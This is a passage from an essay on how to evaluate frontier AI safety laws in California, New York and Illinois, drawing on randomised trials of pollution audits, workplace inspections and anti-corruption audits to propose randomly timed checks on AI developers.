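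A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out products under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that companies raised about 15% more money after entering the British financial regulator's sandbox. This is evidence about how investors responded, but it doesn't show whether customers were safer. The participants may also have been more promising from the start, because companies apply to join and the regulator chooses among them. When more companies qualify than a sandbox can take, choosing participants by lottery would give a fairer comparison.

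An expiry date forces legislators to review a law, and makes a failed one more likely to end. It can also give opponents a chance to remove a law that works. That risk is smaller if the law states in advance which measurements legislators should use to decide whether to renew it, and pays for someone independent to collect them.

Outside researchers also need access to the records, as the heavy redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. Casper and colleagues propose giving authorities the full documents and the public a redacted version. New York is funding a university centre that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through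 a system that financial regulators already use.

### Three states with the same companies

New American state laws seem to offer a staggered start. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as very similar, except that only Illinois requires independent audits.

| State | Most duties begin | Independent audits begin |
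|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Not required |
| New York | January 2027 | Not required |
| Illinois | January 2027 (safety frameworks in January 2028) | January 2028 |

Frontier developers offer the same models across the country, so researchers can't compare Illinois with New York before and after the audits begin, as they could with kitchens if these were restaurant laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in one of the three states, which means practically every major frontier developer in the world. The Illinois audits will start for all the large developers at once, leaving no similar company unaudited. Comparing 2028 with 2027 will mix the effect of the audits with a year of technical progress.

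Another reason New York's law is hard to evaluate is that developers will have spent a year complying with California's by January 2027. A comparison over time could therefore show at most what New York's law adds. For example, New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A shorter deadline may change when incidents enter the records without changing how many occur.

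The Illinois law does create some variation in timing. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a company that becomes a large frontier developer after the law takes effect gets 90 days before its audit duty applies. The definition requires annual revenue above $500 million, so companies that reach that level later will start audits later. But a company that has just passed that level is probably also hiring quickly, serving more customers and training larger models. Any of these could change its incident rate around the time its audits begin.

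### Rules assigned by lottery

The Illinois law also leaves developers to hire their own auditors, but sets criteria for the auditors' independence (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). A randomised trial tested changes to a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to pay for annual pollution audits and chose the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's regulator to study 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half, the regulator assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of the measurements repeated. Later, it also paid auditors more for accuracy.

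In the trial, auditors whom the factories neither chose nor paid were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The trial changed several things together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered most. Software is also harder to inspect than factory emissions. But the trial is good evidence that auditors can report more honestly when the company they audit doesn't choose or pay them, and a state could adopt that change without waiting for an AI trial.

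Regulators have randomised other rules too. In Surat, Gujarat, the state put a random half of 317 factories under a market in pollution permits and left the others under the old rules. Greenstone and colleagues (2025) found that the market cut emissions of soot and dust by 20–30%. In California, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces that safety officials had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4%, with no detectable loss of jobs.

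Random inspections can also waste effort. In another Gujarat trial, Duflo and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate at some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, and the extra visits found fewer extreme polluters than the inspectors' usual visits, because inspectors already had a good idea where to look. A regulator could keep most of its inspections for the companies it is concerned about and assign a small share at random to measure the effect of inspection.

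Many people object that randomly putting different burdens on similar companies is unfair, and this objection has succeeded in court. In 2018, the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved an experiment that would have set different limits on trading fees for different groups of shares. Stock exchanges sued, and in 2020 a federal appeals court struck the plan down. It held that the commission had no authority to impose costly and unequal requirements merely to find out whether there was a problem worth regulating. American legislators who want randomised rules would therefore be wise to authorise them explicitly.

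The objection is weaker when a regulator can't inspect everyone anyway. Brazil chose towns for anti-corruption audits by public lottery, which made it harder for officials to target political opponents. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8%.

With only five large developers, randomly choosing which companies to inspect would reveal little, but a state could randomise the timing of checks within each company. Five companies over two years provide 120 company-months. If half of those months included a surprise check, researchers could compare what happened after months with and without one. But the comparison would miss deterrence, because a company that expects a check at any time has a reason to be careful every month. To measure that effect, the state could announce a 10% chance of a check for some quarters and a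 50% chance for others. Each company would face both rates over the two years, so none would be burdened more than its rivals for long.
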